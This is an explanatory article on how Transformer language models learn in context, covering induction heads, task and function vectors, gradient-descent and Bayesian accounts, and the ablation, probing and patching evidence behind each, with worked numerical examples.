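# How Transformers Learn from Their Prompts: Induction Heads, Task Vectors, Gradient Descent and the Question of Mesa-Optimisers

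## What in-context learning is and what would explain it

In-context learning is an improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from information in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most language models are Transformers, neural networks that take in a stretch of text and predict what comes next. A very short prompt is enough to show the effect. This one has two worked examples and a query:

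> Japan: Tokyo
> Peru: Lima
> Kenya:

Given the prompt "Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima, Kenya:", a capable model continues with "Nairobi". Given only "Kenya:", it might just as well continue with a headline or a population figure. If the examples are changed to "Japan: yen" and "Peru: sol", it continues with "shilling". Changing a neural network's behaviour in this way usually means training it on capitals or currencies until its weights shift. Here, processing the prompt somehow produces the change while the weights stay exactly the same, and the effect disappears with the prompt.

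Interest in the effect dates mainly from OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared the model's answers when the prompt contained an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), an instruction with one worked example, or as many examples as it could hold, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. On an artificial task that required removing random symbols from words, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and rose more steeply in larger models.

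Brown and colleagues meant the term "in-context learning" to leave open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training. They suspected that the answer varies by task. They thought a model might learn word unscrambling from the prompt, but that it must learn translation during training. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes the mechanism as still an open question.

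### Inside a Transformer

A Transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in, so that every token position carries a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update in layer $\ell$ as follows (leaving out some rescaling steps):

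$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can isolate what one component added to it and remove or replace that contribution. Most experiments on in-context learning in language models depend on this.

Attention, the first of the two terms that a layer adds, moves information from one position to another. A layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. At position $t$ a head computes a query, $q_t = W_Q h_t$, and for every position $s$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key, $k_s = W_K h_s$, and a value, $v_s = W_V h_s$. It then adds the following to the residual stream at $t$:

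$$W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax function produces weights $a_{t,s}$ that are positive and add up to one, so the head takes a weighted average of the values, with more weight on positions whose keys better match the query. Roughly, the queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what information it takes from them. The four matrices $W$ stay fixed after training, but the queries, keys and values all depend on the text, so one head can do quite different things on different prompts.

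The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only attention can therefore carry information from "Tokyo" and "Lima" to the prediction after "Kenya:", although MLPs can process that information before and after attention moves it.

A transformer is trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Tasks and worked examples are not part of this objective. After training, the weights are frozen, and only the internal vectors change from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning,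 bases its definition of in-context learning on this fact and compares the examples in a prompt to temporary training data.

### Two measures with one name

The literature uses "in-context learning" for two different measurements. Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers when the prompt holds a few worked examples of a task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, for instance, gave their models ten examples and a query, on 19 tasks. The other measurement needs no tasks at all. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, took ordinary text and compared the loss on the 50th token with the loss on the 500th:

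$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

A large value means that the model predicts much better when it has more preceding text. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the two positions were somewhat arbitrary. Their models process 512 tokens at a time, so the 500th is near the end, and by the 50th the language and type of document are already clear. Other choices of position did not change their conclusions. They preferred this measure because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, though they accepted that it cannot isolate a particular ability. The measure was called the "ICL score" until Yin and Steinhardt proposed "token-loss difference" to end the confusion.

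Suppose a model improves only at repeating names and phrases that have already occurred. A long news article repeats many names, so the 500th token becomes easier to predict while the 50th hardly changes, and the token-loss difference goes up. The model does no better on the Kenya prompt, because "Nairobi" does not appear in it.

Something close to the reverse has happened in practice. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models of a billion weights on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the passage. This excluded 31.7% of tokens and removed most of the reward for copying. That model's token-loss difference got worse over training, while the ordinary model's improved sharply. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, the altered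 model scored 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Each model was trained only once, though a comparison at 2.8 billion weights showed the same pattern.

Few-shot accuracy has faults too. When a task has only a few possible answers, the right one often appears in the examples. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never shared the query's answer, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 15.1% overall, and from 39.2% to 4.7% on tasks that involve whole sentences. Much of its earlier score presumably came from repeating answers in the examples. Few-shot accuracy also includes what a model can do without examples. GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA with examples, but it already scored 64.3% with none.

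The token-loss difference is an improvement, but it grows when the early loss is higher as well as when the later loss is lower. A hypothetical model whose loss drops from 3.4 to 2.7 scores higher on this measure than one whose loss drops from 3.0 to 2.5, although it predicts worse at both positions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case. A looped model, which runs one block of its layers twice, showed a larger drop than an ordinary model but still had the higher loss at the end of the text. It also scored higher on few-shot arithmetic word problems, so its higher loss did not mean it was worse at few-shot learning.

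A claim that some mechanism "drives in-context learning" therefore means little unless we know which measure it is based on. Yin and Steinhardt found that the heads whose removal most worsens one measure are mostly different from those that matter most for the other.

### Rule, algorithm and components

Explanations of in-context learning also differ in what they are meant to explain. For example, a model might answer 10 when its prompt contains the pairs 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6 and the query 5.

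One question is which rule connects the model's prompts with its answers. The model may be fitting a line through the origin to the examples. Or it may have been trained only on doubling and double every query regardless of the examples. The two rules give the same answer on this prompt but would give different answers on a prompt with 1 → 3 and 2 → 6.

Suppose the model does fit a line. It could still find the slope in different ways. It could compute the slope in one go, as the sum of the products $xy$ over the sum of the squares $x^2$, which is 28/14 = 2. Or it could use gradient descent, the method behind ordinary training, starting from a slope of zero and repeatedly correcting it in the direction that reduces the squared error. With a step size of 0.05, the slope goes from 0 to 1.4, then 1.82, then 1.946, and after ten steps the answer to the query is within 0.0001 of 10. The two algorithms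 are therefore hard to tell apart from their final answers alone.

Whichever algorithm the model uses, we can also ask which heads and MLPs carry it out. This division of questions resembles the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying the brain. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies Marr's levels to language models but warns that neural networks blur the line between an algorithm and its implementation.

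Four accounts of in-context learning dominate the research:

- Induction heads: certain attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it.
- Task vectors: the network condenses the examples into an internal vector that stands for the task, and this vector makes it perform the task on the query.
- Gradient descent: the layers carry out steps of gradient descent on the examples, with the temporary result held in the internal vectors and the weights left alone.
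- Bayesian inference: the model weighs up which of the tasks it knows from training probably produced the prompt, and answers accordingly.

These accounts do not all answer the same question. The Bayesian account is mostly about the rule, and is compatible with many ways of computing it. Gradient descent is an algorithm, and induction heads are components that carry out a simple one. The task-vector account identifies where the network holds information about the task and what that information does, but leaves rather open how the network computes the vector from the examples. More than one account can therefore be true of the same model. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) combines two of them. In its theory, a deep Transformer performs Bayesian inference layer by layer, using a circuit that includes function vectors, a version of task vectors built from selected heads.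 The accounts conflict when they give different answers to the same question, as when one attributes few-shot accuracy to one kind of head and another attributes it to a different kind.

If the layers run a learning algorithm of their own, and that algorithm searches for whatever scores best on some internal objective, the trained model may count as a "mesa-optimiser", an optimiser that training has produced inside the network.

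### What each kind of evidence can show

Some of the best-known results on gradient descent are weight constructions, in which a researcher chooses the matrices of a Transformer by hand and proves that the resulting network computes a given algorithm. One that Gan and colleagues describe builds simple operations such as moving, multiplying and dividing numbers, then combines them to perform gradient descent. This proves that a Transformer can implement gradient descent and gives a sufficient number of layers, but it doesn't show that training ever produces those weights or any others that do the same thing. Many constructions also drop the softmax from attention to simplify the algebra, which makes them less like the models people use.

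Researchers often study trained networks by behavioural matching, which means comparing a network's outputs with those of candidate predictors. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small Transformers on sequences from a limited set of Markov chains, processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The networks fell into four phases, depending on whether they memorised the training chains or generalised beyond them, and whether they used the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs. A good match is strong evidence about the rule, at least on the prompts tested, but weak evidence about the algorithm, as the doubling example shows. Gibson and colleagues also traced the phases to separate circuits.

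A probe is a simple decoder that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the slope in the doubling prompt, from the vectors at a given layer. If it succeeds, the information is present there, but the layer may hold only the raw pairs, and the probe may be doing the division itself. This is more likely with a more complex probe. As a check, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels to see how much of its accuracy survives. Even if the probe passes this check, the network may not use the quantity. Failure to read the quantity also does not prove that the information is absent.

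Finding out what a network uses requires interfering with it. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an average. Yin and Steinhardt used the average, since setting an output to zero can push the network into states it never enters in normal operation. A large drop in performance is evidence that the component mattered. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because networks have redundant pathways and another component may have compensated. A component can also belong to two categories at once. The heads that Yin and Steinhardt classed as copying heads tended to score fairly high as task-encoding heads too, so to compare the two kinds meaningfully, they had to leave the top scorers of one kind in place while removing the other.

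Activation patching instead copies an internal vector from one run into another. If inserting a vector from the capitals prompt into a run on "Kenya:" alone makes the model output "Nairobi", then that vector is enough to trigger the task in that setting. This doesn't show how the network produced the vector from the examples. Such experiments also usually give only a partial explanation. Barez and colleagues estimate that the circuits researchers isolate typically account for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour under study.

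Explanations of in-context learning are harder to establish in larger models. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, as measured by the token-loss difference. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, where they could ablate heads and work out the mechanism from the weights, but medium and correlational for large models.

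## Induction heads: matching earlier text and copying what followed

Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of web text for training language models, appear earlier in their context of about 4,000 tokens. A model that copies well therefore has an advantage in predicting much of this text.

If A came just before B earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely when A comes up again. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described these heads in very small Transformers. On the induction-head account, most in-context learning is exact or approximate copying of this kind.

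Olsson and colleagues then proposed that similar heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size, including large ones. These heads would complete patterns of the form [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* only has to resemble A, and B\* only B. In a translation, for example, A\* and A might be the same word in French and in English. They compared this to a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar case in its data and returns its answer. Here the data are the earlier text.

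### The two-head circuit

Suppose a model has processed the sequence *a b c d a*. The only earlier *a* came just before *b*, so an induction head should make *b* more likely as the next token. This takes two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the first layer is a previous-token head. It attends from each position to the position before it and copies that token into the residual stream. The vector at position 2 then encodes, in separate directions, that the current token is *b* and the previous token was *a*.

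The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, it computes its query from the current token, *a*, and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote to the residual stream. The key at position 2 therefore represents *a*, even though the token there is *b*. Only this key matches the query, so the head attends to position 2. The head's value matrix reads *b* from that position, and its output matrix raises the score for *b* as the next token.

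If a match adds 5 to the score before the softmax, and everything else adds nothing, the numbers at position 5 are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | d | a |
| Previous token (used for the key) | none | a | b | c | d |
| Score against the query *a* | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) gives a full set of weights that work like this. Each vector in the construction has three slots, for the current token, the previous token and the output. As the score for a match grows, the attention on all the other positions goes to zero.

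A single layer can't do the same. The head should attend to *b* in *a b c d a* and to *d* in *c b a d a*. But both sequences have *b* at position 2, *d* at position 4 and *a* at position 5. In the first layer, the score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions and the positions themselves, so *b* gets the same score in both sequences, and so does *d*. To favour *b* in one and *d* in the other, the head would need keys that contain the preceding token, and only an earlier layer could have put it there.

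One-layer models use a cruder method. Elhage and colleagues found that their heads learn which tokens tend to go together across a gap, as in "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A head that makes both of these more likely must also make the mistaken "keep … in bay" more likely. The heads also copy. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did significant copying, raising the probability of earlier tokens wherever those tokens could plausibly come next. But plausibility here depends only on statistics the head learned in training.

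An induction head doesn't need those statistics. To check this, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also fitted the explanation. The keys of these heads drew on a single first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token. The matrices responsible for matching and for copying had strongly positive eigenvalues, as expected of matrices that map each token onto itself. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that a matrix can have positive eigenvalues without copying every token, so the eigenvalues are good evidence but not proof.

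Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random text, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token it attends to. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head does the first of these. Because the definition is based on behaviour, heads with different wiring can meet it. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a different circuit, in which an earlier head looks up the *position* of the previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it.

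### Six arguments from 34 models

Olsson and colleagues tested their hypothesis by analysing 34 Transformers, from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion weights, and running more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They made six arguments for the hypothesis.

They first compared the timing of several changes during training. Early on, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms.) In the small models the jump came a little earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. As the difference jumped, certain heads suddenly acquired high prefix-matching scores, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

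Predictions for individual tokens also changed as we would expect from copying. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", because the name had already occurred. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. I find the new mistake more persuasive evidence of copying than the improvement, since many things could make a model better at predicting names.

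Still, two things can happen together without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models may be learning to combine heads across layers in general at this point, in which case induction heads would be only one of several new mechanisms. For the large models, they had only about 15 snapshots from all of training, so a coincidence in time is less surprising there. A flat score afterwards also doesn't show that the mechanism behind it stayed the same. Why induction heads form so abruptly is a separate question, but the training data have a large influence.

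The next argument came from changing the architecture. If one-layer models lack in-context learning because their keys can't include the previous token, then supplying that token should fix the problem. Olsson and colleagues replaced each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it, which they called a "smeared key":

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

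Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, which the function $\sigma$ converts to a proportion between 0 and 1. When the proportion is low, the key at position $j$ mostly describes the token at $j-1$, much as if a previous-token head had already copied that information there. With this change, one-layer models went through the jump for the first time, and two-layer models went through it earlier. If induction heads had been only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might still have happened at the original time. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in the token-loss difference, but said that bigger models may have other mechanisms.

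Godey and Artzi have since given models of up to 1.7 billion weights a built-in component that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position. The layers of these models relied on fewer induction heads, which suggests that the new component was doing some of the copying instead. The models scored 28.3 on the few-shot part of a benchmark with long prompts, compared with 20.7 for the version with ordinary attention. But they also got better at predicting tokens they didn't copy, so copying alone can't explain the higher score.

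For small models, the strongest evidence comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from trained models and measured how the token-loss difference changed. In attention-only models, almost all of it came from induction heads. Oddly, removing most of the other heads made the difference larger. Their explanation is that a model can often predict a token either from general knowledge of language or by copying, so when an ablation damages the general knowledge, copying has more left to contribute.

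Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, where in-context learning could come from attention and MLPs working together. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their large models. Larger models have more heads, and each test takes more compute, so the total compute needed grows faster than the size of the model.

For large models, they instead offered a few examples, using three heads in the 13-billion-weight model, all with high prefix-matching scores on random tokens (0.75, 0.85 and 0.94). One repeated names and sentences. Another, given a sentence in English, French and German, attended to the word in the earlier version whose translation should come next, even though the word order differed. The third handled a small classification task, with lines such as "June grape: 1", "purple frog: 2" and "March snake: 0", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month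 or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the point where the number should appear, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type.

These examples make it plausible that induction heads can do more than repeat text, but they cover only three chosen heads on a few tasks. The translation head had a copying score of only 0.20. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers have to process its output further. If so, the head is only part of the mechanism.

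The two remaining arguments are more general. The first is that the known mechanism must help to some extent, because a nearest-neighbour method improves with more data, and that the circuit isn't restricted to exact tokens. It would do approximate matching if its keys and queries held more abstract features. The second is that large models show the same jump as small ones, at about the same height, and nothing in the measurements suggests that a different mechanism takes over as models grow.

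Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Their own data show a weakness in the argument from continuity. After the jump, the token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion weights. Larger models do predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the measure starts at the 50th. Few-shot accuracy, however, improves a lot with size, as GPT-3 showed. The token-loss difference therefore seems to leave out most of what makes large models so much better at learning from examples. Later ablations in language models provide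 evidence against induction heads being the main source of few-shot accuracy.

### From copying to counting

So far each token has had only one earlier match. In the sequence *a b a c a b a*, the final *a* has three, and the tokens after them were *b*, *c* and *b*. An induction head that matches all three equally well gives each of those tokens a third of its attention. Its output then amounts to a probability of 2/3 for *b* and 1/3 for *c*, which is how often each came after *a*.

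Edelman and colleagues called this a statistical induction head. They trained small attention-only Transformers on sequences from Markov chains with two or three symbols, and drew new transition probabilities at random for every sequence. Memorising any one chain was therefore useless, and the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence in front of it. The best estimate isn't quite the raw frequency. If every set of probabilities was equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

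$$P(j \text{ comes after } i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has come after $i$, $N_i$ is the number of times anything has come after $i$, and $k$ is the number of symbols. In the example this gives *b* a probability of 3/6, *c* 2/6 and *a* 1/6. Adding 1 to each count avoids ruling out *a* after only three observations, and it matters less as the sequence gets longer.

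Two-layer models came close to this optimum, but one-layer models never did. The two-layer models' attention patterns matched the construction. The first layer attended one token back, and the second attended to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. During training, these models spent a long phase predicting from the frequencies of single symbols before switching to pairs. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer learned to use both, while models with one head per layer did no better than is possible using pairs.

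This is a case where two of the main accounts are true of the same network. The rule is close to the Bayesian one, and an induction head carries it out. (Some researchers also read the same circuit as a step of gradient descent.)

Exact matches become rarer as the context being matched gets longer, a familiar problem in statistical language modelling. In the earlier sequence *a b a c a b a*, the last two tokens, *b a*, have occurred together only once before, followed by *c*. Strict matching on those two tokens therefore gives *c* a probability of 1 based on a single observation.

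D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that an induction circuit can avoid this by also giving some weight to partial matches. (An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens.) In their construction, several first-layer heads copy the tokens one place back, two places back and so on. A second-layer head then scores each earlier position by how many of those tokens agree with the current context. In its simplest form, the probability of token $m$ is

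$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s = m} e^{\beta n_s}}{\sum_{s} e^{\beta n_s}}$$

where $x_s$ is the token at position $s$, $n_s$ is the number of agreements between the tokens before it and the current context, and $\beta$ controls how much each agreement counts. If $e^\beta$ is 4, the example works out as follows:

| Token | The two tokens before it | Agreement with *b a* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
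| c (position 4) | b a | both | 16 |
| b (position 6) | c a | the latest only | 4 |
| a (positions 3, 5 and 7) | a b, a c, a b | neither | 1 each |

The total is 23, so *c* gets a probability of about 0.70, *b* 0.17 and *a* 0.13. The exact match still counts for most, but it no longer determines the prediction on its own. A very large $\beta$ brings back strict matching, and a $\beta$ of zero ignores the context. Older language models used a similar method, Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, which mixes estimates from shorter and longer contexts in fixed proportions, whereas the proportions in the Transformer depend on how many matches the prompt contains.

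A special token at the start of the text can make predictions more cautious in another way. If the head always gives this token some attention, it can add the same small amount to every possible prediction, as if each symbol had already occurred a few extra times. A network could produce the added ones in Edelman and colleagues' formula this way.

D'Angelo and colleagues then trained two-layer Transformers, including a standard one with MLPs, on sequences of five symbols in which each symbol depended on the previous two. When different contexts were unrelated, models with a start token used the extra counts and came close to the optimum, while models without one relied on partial matches. When contexts that ended in the same symbol had similar continuations, the trained models used partial matches even with a start token, and they outperformed every method that only added a fixed count. A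 version of the hand-built circuit with two trainable numbers did as well as the fully trained networks. This is unusually good evidence for a mechanism, but only in small models on artificial sequences.

### Choosing between earlier matches in language models

Language models face the same difficulty with ordinary words. In a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a head that matches only on "San" cannot choose between them. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested whether induction heads in trained language models can use more of the context.

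They arranged a few random tokens in several fixed orders, such as *abc*, *bca* and *cba*, and joined these chunks at random into sequences. The token after *c* is *a* in *bca* but *b* in *cba*, so a model has to identify which chunk it is in. Harder versions arranged the chunks into repeating patterns. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone.

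Saanum and colleagues found the induction heads with the usual random-token test and then examined where they attended. Heads in early layers attended about equally to all the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. As the sequence went on, some heads in later layers came to attend to the ones from the right kind of chunk. The same difference appeared in ordinary sentences. When a passage mentioned the writer seeing the Alamo and ended at "San", a late head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one hardly distinguished them. The pattern held across 32 such prompts.

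When they set the output of all the induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance on the artificial sequences, and the largest became much worse. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little damage. These results are causal evidence from real language models, which Olsson and colleagues lacked, although setting outputs to zero is a fairly crude way to remove a head.

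The late heads depend on earlier ones. Using probes, Saanum and colleagues identified "context-matching heads", whose outputs can be used to tell whether the current chunk is the same as the previous one. One of these, in the 1.5-billion-weight model, attended one token back. When it was removed, the induction head in the next layer still attended to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right chunk. This suggests that the removed head did more than pass on the previous token, because otherwise its removal should have stopped the induction head from finding successors at all. A plausible reason is that several such heads in a row can pass information forward from progressively further back, much like the copying heads in D'Angelo and colleagues' construction. Saanum and colleagues repeated some of these experiments on four other models, with similar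 results.

### Copying words and copying meanings

All of these sequences contain the right answer word for word. Olsson and colleagues also hypothesised, more ambitiously, that the same heads often handle cases where the answer only resembles something in the prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that mostly different heads handle the two kinds of case.

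They worked with four language models of about 7 to 8 billion weights. To find heads that copy whole words, they used words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes *w*, *ax* and *wing*. They took each head's output from a run where the word was about to be repeated and patched it into a run where the word had not occurred before, at the point where *w* would come next. If this made the model more likely to produce *ax* one step later, the head had presumably carried the whole word, not just its next token. They called these concept induction heads. They used a similar test with random tokens to find heads that copy one token at a time.

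The two rankings had little overlap. The token heads attended to the next token to copy, as ordinary induction heads do, but the concept heads tended to attend to the last token of the next word, where models usually store the whole word's meaning.

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words followed by the beginning of a matching list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or the same words. They removed selected heads by replacing each head's output with its average. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Removing token heads ruined the model's copying of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, presumably because either kind of head is enough. With 32 token heads removed, it began to paraphrase sentences it would otherwise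 have repeated exactly.

The separation was less clean in one of the four models, Pythia-6.9b, and weaker for words that consist of a single token. The two kinds of head may also be connected through their training history, since some of the best concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had earlier been good token copiers. The results support the idea that language models do approximate matching with attention. But evidence about heads chosen for copying random tokens, including the evidence from the jump in training, doesn't automatically apply to the heads that do the approximate matching.

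Even a concept head needs something suitable to copy. In the translation task, the prompt already contains the meaning of the answer in another language, but in "Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima, Kenya:", nothing means Nairobi. A head could loosely match Kenya to Peru, attend to Lima, and might pass on the information that the answer should be a capital city. Another part of the network would still have to supply Nairobi.

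## Task vectors: compressing the examples into a representation of the task

On the task-vector account, the model turns the examples in "Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima, Kenya:" into a vector that represents something like "give the capital". Later layers apply this vector to Kenya and produce "Nairobi" using what the model learned about Kenya in training, so the prompt doesn't have to contain the answer.

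Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, wrote the idea as

$$T([S,x]) = f\bigl(x;\,\mathcal{A}(S)\bigr)$$

Here $T$ is the Transformer, $S$ the set of examples and $x$ the query. One part of the computation, $\mathcal{A}$, turns the examples into a vector without using the query. The other part, $f$, answers the query from that vector without using the examples. A Transformer doesn't have to split the computation this way, because attention gives every layer access to both the examples and the query. A nearest-neighbour method, for instance, would have to search the examples again for each new query, unless the vector stored them all.

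### Swapping the vector at the last separator

Hendel and colleagues used prompts like "Japan → Tokyo, Peru → Lima, Kenya →" and looked for the task vector at the final arrow. But the arrow's residual stream may already contain information about Kenya, or even the answer. They therefore ran the examples with a dummy query, such as Brazil, and saved the vector at the final arrow after some layer $L$. Then they ran the model on "Kenya →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector at layer $L$ with the saved one. This second prompt contained no examples, and the saved vector contained no information about Kenya. If the model answers "Nairobi", it must have combined the saved vector with information that attention moved from the word "Kenya" to the arrow.

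They tried this on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, choosing the best $L$ for each. The 18 tasks involved manipulating letters, translating words, changing word forms and recalling facts, always with a one-token answer. The procedure kept about 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy, while bare prompts without the vector reached 10–20%. On the country-to-capital task, LLaMA-13B scored 17% on bare prompts, 84% with the vector and 86% with the examples.

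Some task vectors fail, which the average doesn't show. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if accuracy with it is close to few-shot accuracy and higher than accuracy without examples. LLaMA-13B's vector for capitals easily meets both conditions. But when Pythia-2.8B translated English words into Spanish, its accuracy was 10% without the vector or examples, 26% with the vector and 76% with examples, so the vector arguably fails the first condition.

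Hendel and colleagues also tested whether the vector overrides examples that remain in the prompt. They gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed verbs being turned into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples showed the last item of a list being picked and the vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first 78% of the time. So the vector can largely override the examples, though in a run without an inserted vector, the later layers may still use some information directly from the examples.

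### Building the vector from a few heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) independently found much the same thing in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They first averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to a prompt with no examples. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The residual stream also contains much other information, so they looked for the attention heads that add the task information to it.

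For each head $a$ and task $t$, they averaged the head's output at the last token over many correct prompts. Call this average $\bar a^t$. They then shuffled the answers, giving prompts like "Japan: Lima, Peru: Tokyo, Kenya:", which make the model less likely to say "Nairobi". Finally they ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ while replacing the output of that one head with $\bar a^t$, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ went up:

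$$\mathrm{CIE}(a \mid \tilde p) = P\bigl(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^t\bigr) - P\bigl(y \mid \tilde p\bigr)$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If "Nairobi" has a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the head scores 0.06. Averaging these scores over all tasks and shuffled prompts gives one number per head, and the top scorers are the function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs:

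$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \text{top heads}} \bar a^t$$

The same heads are used for every task, and only their outputs differ. To get the capital from the bare prompt "Kenya:", the experimenter adds $v_{\text{capital}}$ to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. This gave the right capital for 83.2% of bare country prompts.

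Averaged over six tasks (capitals, antonyms, capitalisation, English to French, past tense and plurals), accuracy was:

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, plus vector | No examples | No examples, plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

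These figures include only queries that the model got right when it had ten good examples, so they measure how much of the model's ability the vector recovers. With no examples in the prompt, the vectors recovered 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B on 34 further tasks. The vector does much better with shuffled examples than with none, presumably because a shuffled prompt still shows the format and the kinds of words that can serve as answers.

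### What the vector carries into other text

Todd and colleagues also added function vectors to ordinary sentences, to test whether the vectors encoded the task and not just the format of word-pair lists. GPT-J almost never completes "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but it did so 67.7% of the time when the antonym vector was added. With the capitals vector added, it continued "When you think of Netherlands," with "you think of Amsterdam". The English–French vector sometimes made the model continue in French after it had translated the word.

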